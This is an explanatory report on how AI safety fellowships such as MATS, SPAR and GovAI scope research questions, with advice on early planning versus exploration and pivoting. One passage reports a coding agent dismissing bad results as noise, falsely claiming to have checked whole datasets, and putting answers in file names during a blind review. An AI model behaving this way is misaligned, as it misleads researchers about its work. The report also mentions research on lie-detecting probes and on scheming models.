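# Scoping the research question early in AI safety fellowships and mentorship programs

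## How the fellowships work and who chooses the question

An AI safety fellowship is a research program, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer to the field (the fellow) carries out a project under an experienced researcher (the mentor). They usually meet weekly. Fellows are called "scholars" in older MATS documents and "mentees" at SPAR. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many fellowships also include projects in AI governance, which concerns the laws, institutions and company practices that surround those systems.

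A fellow has ten or twelve weeks to find a question, do the work and present it, whereas a doctoral student can spend much of the first year looking for a question.

### Length, hours and mentor time

MATS is a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London that began in late 2021. It used to be called SERI MATS, and "MATS" later stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS told prospective applicants that it had supported more than 500 researchers by January 2026. Its summer 2026 round ran for 12 weeks from June and was planned as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then moved to three fellowships a year by adding its first autumn round, which lasted 10 weeks and ended on December 4. The winter 2027 round is 12 weeks long. The program was much smaller in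 summer 2023, when 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors in a research phase of about eight weeks, after a month of training.

MATS does not require experience in AI safety, and many of its fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. It is still selective, and accepted 69 of 461 applicants in summer 2023. Applicants now fill in a general form, then go through interviews, coding tests or work tests, depending on the mentors they hope to work with.

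A fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. Over 12 weeks of 40 hours, that comes to at least 12 hours of meetings for 480 hours of work. A fellow who misunderstands the question may not find out for almost a week. Some mentors give more time. According to MATS, two to three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Research managers employed by the program also meet weekly with most fellows and help with research strategy and stalled projects. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those who want to continue can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, during which many turn their project into a paper.

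The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by the organization Kairos, is part-time and remote. SPAR opened its spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, with more than 130 projects, and called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to that date. Fellows range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and many have never done research. They commit 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, so even a SPAR fellow who commits the most hours has little more than half the working time of a MATS fellow.

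SPAR mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week, which is more than the MATS minimum, but a mentor can take on several fellows. Kairos counted 80 projects and 309 fellows in 55 countries in the fall 2025 round, or nearly four fellows per project. SPAR requires regular written reports. The round ends with a Demo Day, which SPAR describes as an online conference where fellows present their research to people from AI safety organizations.

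GovAI, an AI governance research organization, runs full-time, three-month fellowships. The next London round lasts 12 weeks, from January 18 to April 9, 2027, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network, and GovAI offered weekly meetings with that supervisor in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Fellows can produce a report, a white paper, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. These take very different amounts of work, so a fellow has to choose the form of the answer along with the question. Research managers help with both.

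Other programs fall between these. Pivotal Research ran a nine-week fellowship in London in summer 2026. Fellows met weekly with a mentor and had a research manager whose duties included helping with scoping. AI Safety Camp forms teams that work together online for three months.

### What scoping and pivoting mean

Scoping a project means narrowing a topic to a question the fellow can answer with the available time, skills and resources, and stating in advance what would count as an answer.

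For example, the topic of deception in language models (the programs behind chatbots) covers whether these models ever mislead the people who test them, how anyone would notice, and what kind of training makes deception more or less likely. Nobody could finish this topic in ten weeks because it has no defined endpoint.

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict whether the answer is a lie. A fellow with ten weeks might narrow the question to whether a probe trained on one kind of lie, false answers to trivia questions, also catches another, false claims about a product in a simulated sales conversation. The fellow picks one model that anyone can download, collects a few hundred trivia answers and a few hundred sales claims, half of each honest, and measures how often the probe is right.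 Guessing would score 50%. If the probe scores 95% on trivia and 55% on sales claims, it has mostly learned something about trivia. If it scores 90% on both, it has learned something more general, at least across these two settings. The fellow knows before starting that either result would answer the question.

The narrow question leaves out most of what made the topic interesting, including whether models ever deceive anyone without being told to.

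To pivot is to change the research question or the approach after work has begun. Suppose the fellow discovers in week three that the model refuses to lie to customers. The probe now has nothing to catch. A small pivot keeps the question and replaces the sales conversation with a card game that calls for bluffing, which might cost a few days. A larger one drops the probe and asks which instructions get the model to lie at all. That could be the better project, but it throws away much of the first three weeks and leaves seven. (Fixing a bug or adding more trivia questions is ordinary work and not a pivot.)

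Some mentors look for this flexibility when they choose fellows. For a stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens, MATS wants people who are "happy to pivot in response to findings or feedback".

### Who chooses

At SPAR, mentors do much of the scoping before fellows arrive. Mentors propose projects, and fellows apply to the ones they like. SPAR tells prospective mentors that a proposal is a good fit if it can be completed in three months of part-time work and has a clear theory of change, meaning a step-by-step account of how the research would reduce risk from AI. For the spring 2026 round, mentors had to apply by December 5 and research began on February 16, so each project existed in outline at least ten weeks before a fellow started on it. According to the listing in Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, SPAR recruited mentors for fall 2026 on much the same terms.

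The outlines can be quite specific. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one from Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, on detecting harmful intent in AI agents. Its outline already specified the technique (finding patterns in a model's internal activity that go with deception or power-seeking) and the thing to build, a mechanism that halts the agent before it acts. A fellow who joins such a project still has plenty to decide, but the topic and method are already set.

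Teams at AI Safety Camp also join projects that the organizers have already selected. Because the lists are public, Garg could collect projects and mentor streams from four programs in December 2026 and sort them by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what deserves study. Fellows then choose mainly through their applications.

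GovAI's research fellows choose their own topic, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered the same freedom in Washington. In London, fellows spend the first two weeks, a sixth of the program, exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with input from their supervisor. GovAI selects applicants partly for their ability to prioritize between research directions and to judge which ones are feasible.

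Not all fellows start the two weeks from nothing. GovAI noted in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) that some fellows had moved into subjects entirely new to them while others had extended earlier work. Fellows extending earlier work may arrive with the question half scoped. GovAI also has a track where fellows do not set the topic. According to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, they take on projects outside traditional research that GovAI or a partner organization has pitched, such as planning a series of events or writing policy memos.

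MATS contains nearly the whole range within one program. Applicants apply to streams, each of which follows the research agenda of one or more mentors, so the agenda limits the question from the start. What happens inside a stream varies a great deal:

- **The mentor assigns it.** In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the fellow "significant tactical freedom". In another, on scheming (roughly, a model hiding its real aims from its overseers), the mentors set the direction but warned applicants that the exact project might still be unclear at the start.
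- **The fellow picks from a list.** The pathogen-defense mentors offer a short list and talk it over with each fellow. The Anthropic stream begins with a session in which researchers pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try some out, then submit their preferences, and the stream matches them to projects in week two.
- **They shape it together.** At ARC the mentor and fellow discuss possible projects and decide which makes most sense, given ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows there work on more than one. A summer 2026 stream on the mathematical foundations of trust in AI aimed to settle each topic by week two, according to MATS.
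- **The fellow decides.** One biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude", subject to the mentor's agreement that the project is useful and viable, and lets them try several projects in the first week.

The scheming stream is an example of how the word "assigned" can be misleading. A fellow who is assigned a direction still has to turn it into a question, and may have as much scoping left to do as a fellow who chose freely.

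MATS tells applicants that fellows typically scope the project with their mentor in the early weeks. The major exception is Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and has his fellows explore at length before their 12 weeks begin. He puts about 32 candidates through five weeks of online exploration and takes only some of them into the full program. For summer 2026, that phase ran from February 2 to March 6, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

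It is harder to establish how common each arrangement is today. When MATS asked its fellows in summer 2023, about a quarter said they had total creative control over their research direction. About another quarter had picked from a list or worked on an assigned project, and the remaining half placed themselves somewhere in between. The program had only 15 mentors, so two or three of them working differently could have changed those shares noticeably, and the figures may not hold today. They also don't show when fellows settled on their questions, since a fellow with total control might do so on the first day or in the sixth week.

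Control of the question and the timing of its choice tend to go together, since a mentor who owns the question has usually outlined it before the fellow arrives. That means comparisons between programs can mislead. SPAR fellows start with a project that is already outlined, but they also work part-time, remotely and often in teams. If their completion rate differed from that of GovAI's fellows, the early choice of question would be only one of several possible reasons.

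Advisers disagree about how fellows should spend the first weeks. Some say fellow and mentor should settle the question at the start, because each week spent choosing it comes out of the ten or twelve available for the work. Others say newcomers cannot yet tell a good question from a poor one, so they should try several quickly and expect to change course. Advisers often add that early scoping with a mentor, together with explicit permission to pivot, strongly predicts whether a project finishes. This is a hypothesis that combines parts of both positions. Testing it would require knowing when each fellow settled the question, whether the fellow later changed it, and whether the fellow finished.

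## The case for settling the question early

A fellow who spends three weeks of a ten-week program choosing a question has seven left to answer it, and part of the last week goes to preparing a talk. Ten weeks is short even without that delay. In winter 2023-24, the MATS research phase ended on March 15, and MATS expected fellows to turn their projects into publications during the extension that followed. The extension's milestones included the May 22 deadline for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Fellows with a place in the extension had almost ten more weeks to meet that deadline, but about a quarter of those who applied did not get a place.

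A mentor at ERA, an AI fellowship in Cambridge, warned a group of about six fellows in the first week of a summer program that junior researchers often overestimate how feasible a broad question is. One of the mentor's examples was a proposal to find gaps in "evals", the tests of what AI models can do, which a fellow could think about for months without producing anything concrete.

Mentors can also misjudge how much a short project can achieve. In winter 2023-24, far fewer mentors found that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than ten weeks allowed. So the claim that mentors know which questions are tractable holds best for those who have already supervised a short project.

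Mentors know better than newcomers which methods work, what has already failed and who is about to publish. Much of this is not in any paper. A fellow in the winter 2026 round learned only by chatting with other fellows over dinner that other researchers were already working on two ideas the fellow would have pursued. The same fellow sometimes learned at the weekly meeting that a full day's work could never have succeeded. A fellow who has a written question in week one can show it to mentors and other fellows that week. Even Neel Nanda, whose candidates explore for five weeks before the full program, advises newcomers to rely on a mentor for their first project or two.

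Writing the question down also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in conversation. The imagined fellow with the lie-detecting probe learned only in week three that the model refused to lie to customers. A written plan would have included a line such as "collect 300 sales claims, half of them false". A mentor reading that line might well have asked whether the model would write the false ones, and twenty trial prompts would have answered that in an afternoon.

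### What MATS asked for

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the assignment for that year's summer fellows, is a detailed example of such a document. It called for about two to five pages, which MATS estimated would take 5 to 8 hours to write, or at most 2% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. If writing a plan can reveal a flaw that would otherwise waste a week, the exercise saves at least as much time as it takes, as long as at least one project in five has such a flaw.

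Fellows had to supply:

- a project description of no more than 120 characters, and an abstract of no more than 1,000
- a threat model, meaning an account of how advanced AI could come to cause serious harm, or a factor that makes such harm more likely
- a theory of change, with the main ways the project could fail and the reasons for choosing it over others
- the planned research activities and outputs
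- a brief outline of what could follow after MATS

Fellows could use bullet points, leave questions open and submit one plan as a team. The character limit does little to screen out vague plans, because "Investigate deception in language models" fits within it, as does "Test whether a lie-detecting probe trained on false trivia answers also catches false sales claims". The 100-point rubric is more demanding.

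The plan's threat model is worth 20 points and has to explain how much the work could matter, whether it is feasible and whether others are neglecting it. A weak entry for the probe project would be "Deceptive AI is dangerous and we need more research on it," which is too general to help anyone choose between two projects. A strong entry would describe a particular failure, such as a model giving false answers to its testers, who then approve it for release. It would also explain why a probe might catch what the testers miss, cite the published research on such probes and name the kinds of lies that research did not cover.

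**Theory of change (40 points).** Graders look for a plausible route from the research to lower risk, an analysis of what could go wrong, and what MATS calls reasoning transparency, which here means a logical argument with its assumptions and uncertainties stated. "Better lie detection will make AI safer" would score poorly. A strong entry would explain what follows from each possible result. If the probe carries over from trivia to sales, testers could train probes on examples that are easy to produce and use them where real examples of deception are scarce. If it doesn't, nobody should rely on a probe trained only on trivia. The entry would also include the limitation that a model told to lie may differ inside from one that lies unprompted, which the project can't settle. Because the probe might respond to tone instead of falsehood, the fellow would plan to match the true and false claims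 in length and style. The rubric also covers research that could be misused, so the fellow should consider whether the results would help someone train a model to evade such probes.

Planned activities and outputs are worth 40 points. The work has to be specific, measurable, "time-bounded", and achievable with the available time, mentorship and computing budget. "Run experiments on deception and write up the results" meets none of these conditions. In a strong entry, the fellow would collect 300 trivia answers and 300 sales claims by the end of week two, train the probe in week three and test it in week four. The fellow would then repeat the test on a second model in weeks five to seven and spend the remaining time on a blog post and a talk. The entry would also include a way to judge the outcome, by comparing the probe's accuracy on each set with guessing.

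The next question in the rubric is how the timeline might change if the planned activities fail. The fellow could write that if the model hasn't produced false sales claims by the end of week one, they will replace the sales conversation with the card game and drop the second model to make up the time. The fellow thus plans a small pivot in advance, while they have little to lose by it. Early scoping in this form allows for a change of course and sets a date for deciding whether to make it.

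Most of the points, though, are for explaining why the project matters. A fellow with an excellent threat model and theory of change could still score 60 with an unworkable schedule.

### Halfway through the program

The plan was due on Friday, July 19, 2024. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, the research phase ran from June 17 to August 23, so the deadline fell at the end of the fifth week of ten. By then a full-time fellow had worked about 200 hours. MATS had also set the deadline halfway through the research phase in summer 2023 and winter 2023-24.

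The MATS plan is a weaker precedent for early scoping because the written assessment came late, although MATS did expect fellows to work out a direction with their mentors before the deadline. To get the full benefit of the rubric, someone would have to apply it in week one or two, when a fellow can still abandon the question without losing much work.

MATS has not since moved the check to the first weeks. It still describes a midway deadline, which falls around the end of week six in a 12-week program. In its January 2026 announcement, MATS also suggested that people who mainly want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers" might reconsider applying.

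The grades were respectable, with an average of 74 out of 100 in summer 2023 and a median of 76 in winter 2023-24. In the summer round, fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the research activities. In the winter round, the median fellow scored 15 out of 20 on the threat model and 32 out of 40 on each of the other parts. Most fellows could evidently describe a workable project by the middle of the program, but they had been working on it for weeks, so we can't tell from the grades whether they could have done so at the start.

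It is also unclear whether a good grade identifies a good project. In an unsigned analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that reviews of the plans correlated only weakly with mentors' evaluations of the fellows, and that the correlation had declined from round to round. Reviewers may have noticed something that mentors missed, or they may have rewarded good writing.

In summer 2023, some mentors thought the plan was a distraction and encouraged their fellows to put research first. Some fellows also neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not intend to apply for the extension. MATS seems to have accepted the mentors' concern, since it wrote in the 2024 assignment that the milestone "should not get in the way of conducting research".

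The time spent on the plan also produced a draft grant application. MATS modeled the plan on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future and supported many fellows during the extension. In winter 2023-24, 42 fellows applied to the fund and 30 received money. At the start of that round, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. MATS gave the plan and its accompanying workshops much of the credit, though it had no comparison group.

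That reply justifies the time spent on the document, but it doesn't show that writing it improved anyone's question. It is also weaker now that MATS arranges funding for the extension itself. Fellows have a different reason to take the plan seriously, because in summer 2025 MATS based admission to the extension largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan.

### Quicker tests

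A fellow can quickly find out whether a question is too vague. Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, uses 11 tests to choose between projects, and several take only minutes. One is whether he can explain the core question in a few sentences. Another is whether he will get feedback within a day, within a week, or only after months. In a ten-week program, a fellow who can't tell whether a project is working until week six has little time left to fix it.

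Sherburn also imagines the possible results and asks whether any of them would change his mind. The probe project passes this test, provided the fellow doesn't already know how well the probe will carry over. He checks whether his mentor could give useful guidance on the subject, whether he can get the data and computing power, and whether using models others have trained would let him run experiments 10 to 100 times faster. Finally, he considers how easily he could leave the project if it failed or something better came along.

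A commenter on *Picking mentors for research programmes* proposed a stricter version of the explanation test, in which a fellow should be able to explain the project's background, motivation and criteria for success to anyone else at MATS in about three minutes. Otherwise, the project is probably too vague or too esoteric. The commenter admitted to not having followed this advice strictly enough. Another commenter replied that it would be bad advice in interpretability, where many good projects depend on concepts that outsiders don't know and newcomers explain badly. This objection seems right, but fellows can easily address it by trying the explanation on someone in the same subfield.

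The ERA mentor would start a governance research project by identifying the audience. A fellow can spend months on an interesting topic, write 20 to 50 pages and then find that nobody in a position to act has any use for them. The mentor advises fellows to name the people they want to influence, such as officials at one agency, and if possible to ask some of them early what they would find useful. A fellow who knows that the reader is an official with ten minutes to spare will probably write a short memo, which saves weeks of work. The mentor writes an outline of one or two pages at the start of a project and sends it to about ten people.

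The mentor allows for exceptions. Some research is worth doing mainly for what the researcher learns, and some policy work has no audience until a crisis creates one. Fellows may also change their priorities, as long as they do so deliberately and don't drift between two projects without finishing either.

### Scoping before the fellow arrives

SPAR leaves most of the scoping to the mentor. Its fellows may have as few as 65 hours in a round, and a plan like the one at MATS could take up an eighth of that time. The mentor's proposal replaces that plan, and it must also suit a team small enough for the mentor to supervise. For spring 2026, SPAR announced its decisions on mentors on December 15 and opened fellow applications two days later, so fellows could compare finished outlines before committing to one.

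SPAR also limits what junior mentors can propose. It typically looks for mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, but junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research, where they are more likely to know what is feasible. SPAR typically turns down projects that need laboratory work, because remote fellows couldn't do it.

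Policy projects on the SPAR list can be as specific as technical ones. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio offered a project called "Regulatory analogues for an outside view on synthesis screening". Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. The fellows learn from how governments have regulated comparable things, and have to find out which comparisons are informative.

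In 2025, SPAR's *Mentor* listing required a midterm and a final report so that each project would have "legible outputs", and SPAR now requires regular reports to make sure that fellows progress steadily. These reports can reveal a stalled project, but a midterm report arrives when half the time has gone, so most bad questions have to be caught at the proposal stage. The proposal also has to stay relevant through the ten weeks or so before research begins, long enough for another group to publish the answer.

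## The case for exploring first and changing course

Fellows who settle on a research question in week one choose it when they know least about it. They may need to run experiments to learn whether the model behaves as expected, or whether an effect is large enough to measure. A mentor can foresee some of this, but often nobody has run the exact experiment before, so early experiments are part of scoping. The imagined fellow with the lie-detecting probe would spend the first few days asking several models to lie about several subjects, and would write the plan after seeing which models lied.

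Newcomers also lack research taste, the judgment to pick promising questions and to see when to drop one. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda compares taste to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with plenty of varied training data, which in this case is research experience. He thinks trying to force taste early can be counterproductive. A fellow who tries five small questions and sees how each turns out probably gets more of this experience than one who spends ten weeks on a single question.

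How much exploring is worthwhile depends on how often questions fail. Suppose a fellow who starts work at once on a bad question hits a dead end after four weeks, and a week of quick trials would have revealed the problem. The trials always take a week and save four when the question is bad, so on average they save time if more than one question in four is bad. Five weeks of trials would take longer than the dead end they prevent, so they would be worthwhile only if they also led to a better question.

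### Three projects in three weeks

In 2022, three MATS fellows worked under John Wentworth, who studies the theory of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe spending their first week on project selection, dropping two projects and moving to a third within three weeks.

They began with a tree of problems on a whiteboard. Working alone, each of them wrote "Alignment" at the top, drew arrows down to the problems that make alignment hard, and then drew further arrows to whatever someone would have to solve first. They merged the three trees and looked for problems that kept coming up. One was that nobody had precise definitions of important concepts such as agency, optimization and value.

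Their first project was therefore to develop a general method for finding the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical definition that captures what people intuitively mean by it. They planned to practice on simple cases, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, before moving on to agency. Then they read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, talked to the alignment researcher Alex Turner, and concluded that it was a bad project.

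The second project was to improve information theory by adapting logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, two theories of reasoning under kinds of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory handles badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve the problem. They didn't have a good one, so they started again.

The third project was an experiment prompted by signs that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, makes language models more agentic, or more inclined to pursue goals. The team would compare a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) before and after reinforcement learning, see whether the changes clustered in a few places, and try to work out which computations make a model agentic.

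They invited readers to talk them out of it, and one commenter argued that agency was too complex to look for directly in the weights, since it depends on things like goals and search that nobody had defined well either. The training that makes a model agentic also changes its skills and goals, and the team would need several more experiments to tell those changes apart. One would be to train an already agentic model toward a new goal that required no new skills. The commenter also recommended starting with small models.

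The team replied that they had considered such experiments. They planned to return parts of the trained model to their original values and watch how its behavior changed, for example in chess. They doubted that a very small model would be capable enough, but agreed to try the easy version first. The post dates from three weeks into the program, before the team had results, so it doesn't establish that the third project was a good one, only that they could test it.

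That was the main lesson they drew. They would have tested the True Names method by asking people to define roundness with it and judging the definitions, which would have been a poor way to tell whether they were on track. They came to recommend quick experiments that produce a lot of information, even when the hypothesis is wrong, over experiments that produce a single number. The probe fellow could apply this by reading the lies the probe misses as well as measuring its accuracy.

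The team had also started by looking for the single most important problem in alignment, and struggled to come up with ideas. They concluded that newcomers can't identify that problem without doing research, and would do better to list several very important problems and work on whichever one they have a clever idea for. They made an exception for people with technical research experience or strong reasons to put one problem first. They also regretted drawing the tree without looking at existing research, which they had put off because they didn't want to copy other people's ideas. They tentatively advised drawing one tree before reading and another afterwards.

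Garrett and colleagues' last lesson was about praise. They were excited when Wentworth called their True Names project "the best he's heard yet", but they explained in a coded footnote that it was among the first projects he had looked at and that the others were even worse. A fellow who hears such praise should ask what the mentor is comparing the project with.

The case supports exploration less than it first appears to, because reading and conversation, rather than experiments, ended the first two projects. Yudkowsky could have asked for his example on the first day if the team had shown him a one-page plan, and the theory of change in the later MATS research plan covers much the same ground. But the team felt that each round of selection had deepened their understanding of alignment, so they may have needed the failed projects to arrive at the third.

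### Nanda's four stages

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides research into four stages, each with its own goal. He had supervised more than 20 papers by then.

In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem, which can take a long search or no time at all if a mentor supplies one. In exploration, the goal is to gain information. The researcher might start with a question as loose as what chat training changes in a language model, then run many quick experiments and look at the results in different ways. Understanding begins once the researcher has a testable hypothesis, such as that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker where the message ends. The goal is then to find out whether the hypothesis is true. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, supports them rigorously enough to convince a skeptic, and writes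 them up.

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck early because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. He recommends using a set of standard ways to learn about a problem and often asking, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" He suggests that researchers who haven't learned anything recently try something else.

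This would be a reason not to grade a fellow's hypothesis in week one, but it doesn't justify leaving newcomers to find their own subject. If they rely on a mentor, as Nanda advises, they can skip most of ideation and explore within a problem that someone experienced considers worthwhile.

He expects researchers to go back a stage when a hypothesis turns out to make no sense or the results are messier than they seemed. He also warns that someone who constantly switches without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. People make different mistakes, so he advises them to work out whether they tend to stay too long on a failing idea or wait for a perfect one.

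Deadlines also limit exploration. Nanda typically recommends that his fellows start distillation a month before a conference deadline. In a ten-week program with a paper due at the end, that would leave about six weeks for everything else.

### A day of experiments, then a document

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a MATS mentor, describes two ways to find a project. Working top-down, he starts from a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work or that a model does something interesting, follows it up, and thinks through which problem it might help with as he goes.

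A bottom-up project may start with a few messages to a model. After about a day of experiments, the researcher writes up the results and why they might matter, sends the document to other researchers, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. In other cases, the researcher writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments to run. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely.

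Perez is wary of any project where an experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and have the result in the morning. He is also wary of a project that needs a month of preparation before the first experiment.

Two of his projects changed course after he got frustrated with slow progress. In one, he was paying crowd workers to write test questions that would show whether models express undesirable aims, such as a desire for power. Each batch took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators he would get language models to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had hundreds of working tests. In the other, he was an intern at DeepMind, searching large collections of Google queries for hard questions, when a colleague suggested that a language model could generate them. The team redirected the whole project that week, and it eventually became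 a paper on using one language model to find the failures of another.

In both cases Perez changed the method first, while he still had a use for the results. He also had something better to switch to. He thinks projects often become traps when they make some progress but never produce a clear result, because continuing always seems useful. It helps to know the alternatives and compare the project with them.

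Perez expects a purely bottom-up approach to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor supplies a good direction or checks that theirs is well motivated. He also advises them against splitting their time between projects, because each one requires a fixed amount of reading, meetings and learning the code. He roughly guesses that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project has a net output close to zero. SPAR fellows work at most 20 hours a week, so they have time for far fewer changes of course than full-time fellows. Perez suggests that junior researchers learn about alternatives through conversation, and pause the main project for a week of trials only if an alternative looks promising.

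He also makes an exception for conceptual work, where an experiment can't settle what would be worth demonstrating. For a demonstration aimed at policymakers, he would talk to people who know them well.

A commenter under the interview objected that Perez was a poor model for choosing projects. The commenter described his method as starting with what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this would reliably lead to publications, but that someone else would probably have done the work anyway and it would change little about how people think or build things.

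Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He acknowledged that the bottom-up approach was controversial among alignment researchers, but argued that some existing research agendas are promising and have too few people carrying them out, so quick and competent work can add a great deal. He said anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor should choose differently, and added that he also works top-down.

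The disagreement is largely about whether the field lacks good ideas more than it lacks people to carry them out, which a newcomer can't judge. For a fellow in a mentor's stream, the mentor has already made that judgment. The objection applies more strongly to fellows who choose their own question. They can learn from quick experiments what works but not whether it matters, so they need the comments on the document as much as the day of experiments.

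### Cheaper trials

Since then, AI coding agents, which write and run code from instructions, have made it much easier to try out a research question. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that anyone trying to get into a field without using language models was making a mistake.

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), a fellow's account of the winter 2026 round, describes a faster way to run experiments. The fellow at first left them running overnight, much as Perez recommends, but then realized that 32 rented processors can do as much computing in half an hour as two can in eight hours. With results in 30 minutes, a fellow can try several versions of an idea in one day. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing in that round and planned to double that amount in the next.

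The fellow used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write the code, but could not supervise many experiments at once. When the fellow tried four serious experiments together, all four had critical logical flaws. The fellow settled on two, plus some smaller analyses.

The agent also made mistakes that could mislead someone deciding whether to drop a question. It dismissed bad results as noise and claimed to have checked whole datasets after looking at a small part. When the fellow asked for a blind review of some examples, it often put the answer in the file name. The fellow was using models from early 2026 and warned that such details would date quickly. But agents have reduced the effort of running a trial much more than the effort of judging it, and a fellow who abandons a good question because of a hidden bug, or keeps a bad one because of a flattering summary, gains nothing from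 the speed.

The fellow belonged to Team Shard, led by Alex Cloud and Alex Turner, who had also helped to end the True Names project. The team spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring with small experiments, and the mentors encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas. The fellow had the impression that most other teams spent no more than two weeks looking at one or two projects. Five weeks is a large share of the program, but fast experiments presumably let the team do more in the remaining seven.

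### Permission to pivot

Some MATS mentors play down research outputs and encourage "pivoting frequently to develop better taste", according to the MATS team's reply to a reader's comment on the summer 2023 report (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The reader had asked about the program's most valuable research. The team replied that it expected more impact from training researchers than from the research they did during the program, and that these goals sometimes conflict. A fellow working with such a mentor could therefore do what the mentor wanted without finishing a project.

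A supervisor can tell students in writing that they may change course. In *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me*, Alex tells university students, "The project will change 1000 times and that is okay." Alex and the students have sometimes switched topics completely after several weeks, and Alex makes clear that this doesn't mean the student is doing badly. Students also get the final decision, since they know the details of the project better than the supervisor. Alex still wants an overview document at the start, with the goal, what the project might show and how, but expects it to change. Some of these students only want course credit, so they may have room for more changes than a fellow with ten weeks.

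Fellows may not ask for a change unless someone tells them it is possible. After the first week, Wentworth sorted his 2022 fellows into teams by drawing names from a hat, and the results were poor. The fellows had more or less resigned themselves to this until someone pointed out that they could ask for different teams. They did, and he readily agreed.

Asking for a new question is hard because the fellow has to admit that weeks of work have led nowhere, and the mentor who hears this also evaluates the fellow for the extension and perhaps for outside funders. Rocket and colleagues recognized that this gives fellows a reason to hide problems from mentors. If the mentor has said nothing about pivoting, a fellow may well assume that asking to pivot will count against them.

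Changing course may count in a fellow's favor. In the same round, MATS asked mentors to rate how well fellows could choose and revise their research direction, including whether they "course-correct from unproductive directions". A fellow who drops a bad question for good reasons should do well on this measure, but it can reassure fellows only if someone tells them about it in advance.

MATS first dealt with the problem in summer 2023 by letting fellows book meetings with coaches who didn't tell mentors what they heard. Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one meeting, but ten fellows accounted for half of the hours. A fellow who didn't ask for help got none, and a mentor might not hear that a project had stalled.

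That autumn, MATS tried a different design with Perez's fellows. A research manager held a mandatory weekly check-in with each of them to ask about the project's progress, obstacles and computing needs, and any feedback for Perez. The manager summarized the answers in a weekly report to Perez, who found that the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made this its main form of support in winter 2023-24, and 92% of the 56 fellows who answered its final survey had met with a research manager at least once.

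Everyone in a stream has the check-in, so a fellow doesn't have to signal trouble by asking for one. But the manager now reports to the person who evaluates the fellow. MATS had planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, which protects fellows but also lets them keep a failing project out of the report. One mentor liked having a check on anything the fellow didn't say directly, while one fellow most valued having someone to "safely talk with about various dilemmas and confusions", so a manager has to be discreet to satisfy both.

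Managers may not always be able to tell whether a question is still worth pursuing. Forty percent of mentors who worked with a manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

Fellows estimated that research management had increased the amount they accomplished by a mean of 14% and a median of 10%. Mentors gave similar estimates, with a mean of 12% and the same median. But when MATS asked about extra productive hours, the median fellow reported 10 over the ten weeks, or 2.5% of a 400-hour program. Managers may have helped fellows choose better work more than they helped them work longer, or the estimates may be imprecise. MATS considered the two questions functionally similar, which makes imprecision more likely. It also had no comparison group. Neither question concerned changes of direction, though one fellow valued the meetings for the chance to question what they were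 working on.

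## What the program records show about finishing

Some advisers want fellows to settle the research question at the start, while others want them to explore first. The two groups disagree about what a fellowship is for, how soon a fellow can recognize a bad question, and how much time a fellow loses by switching to another.

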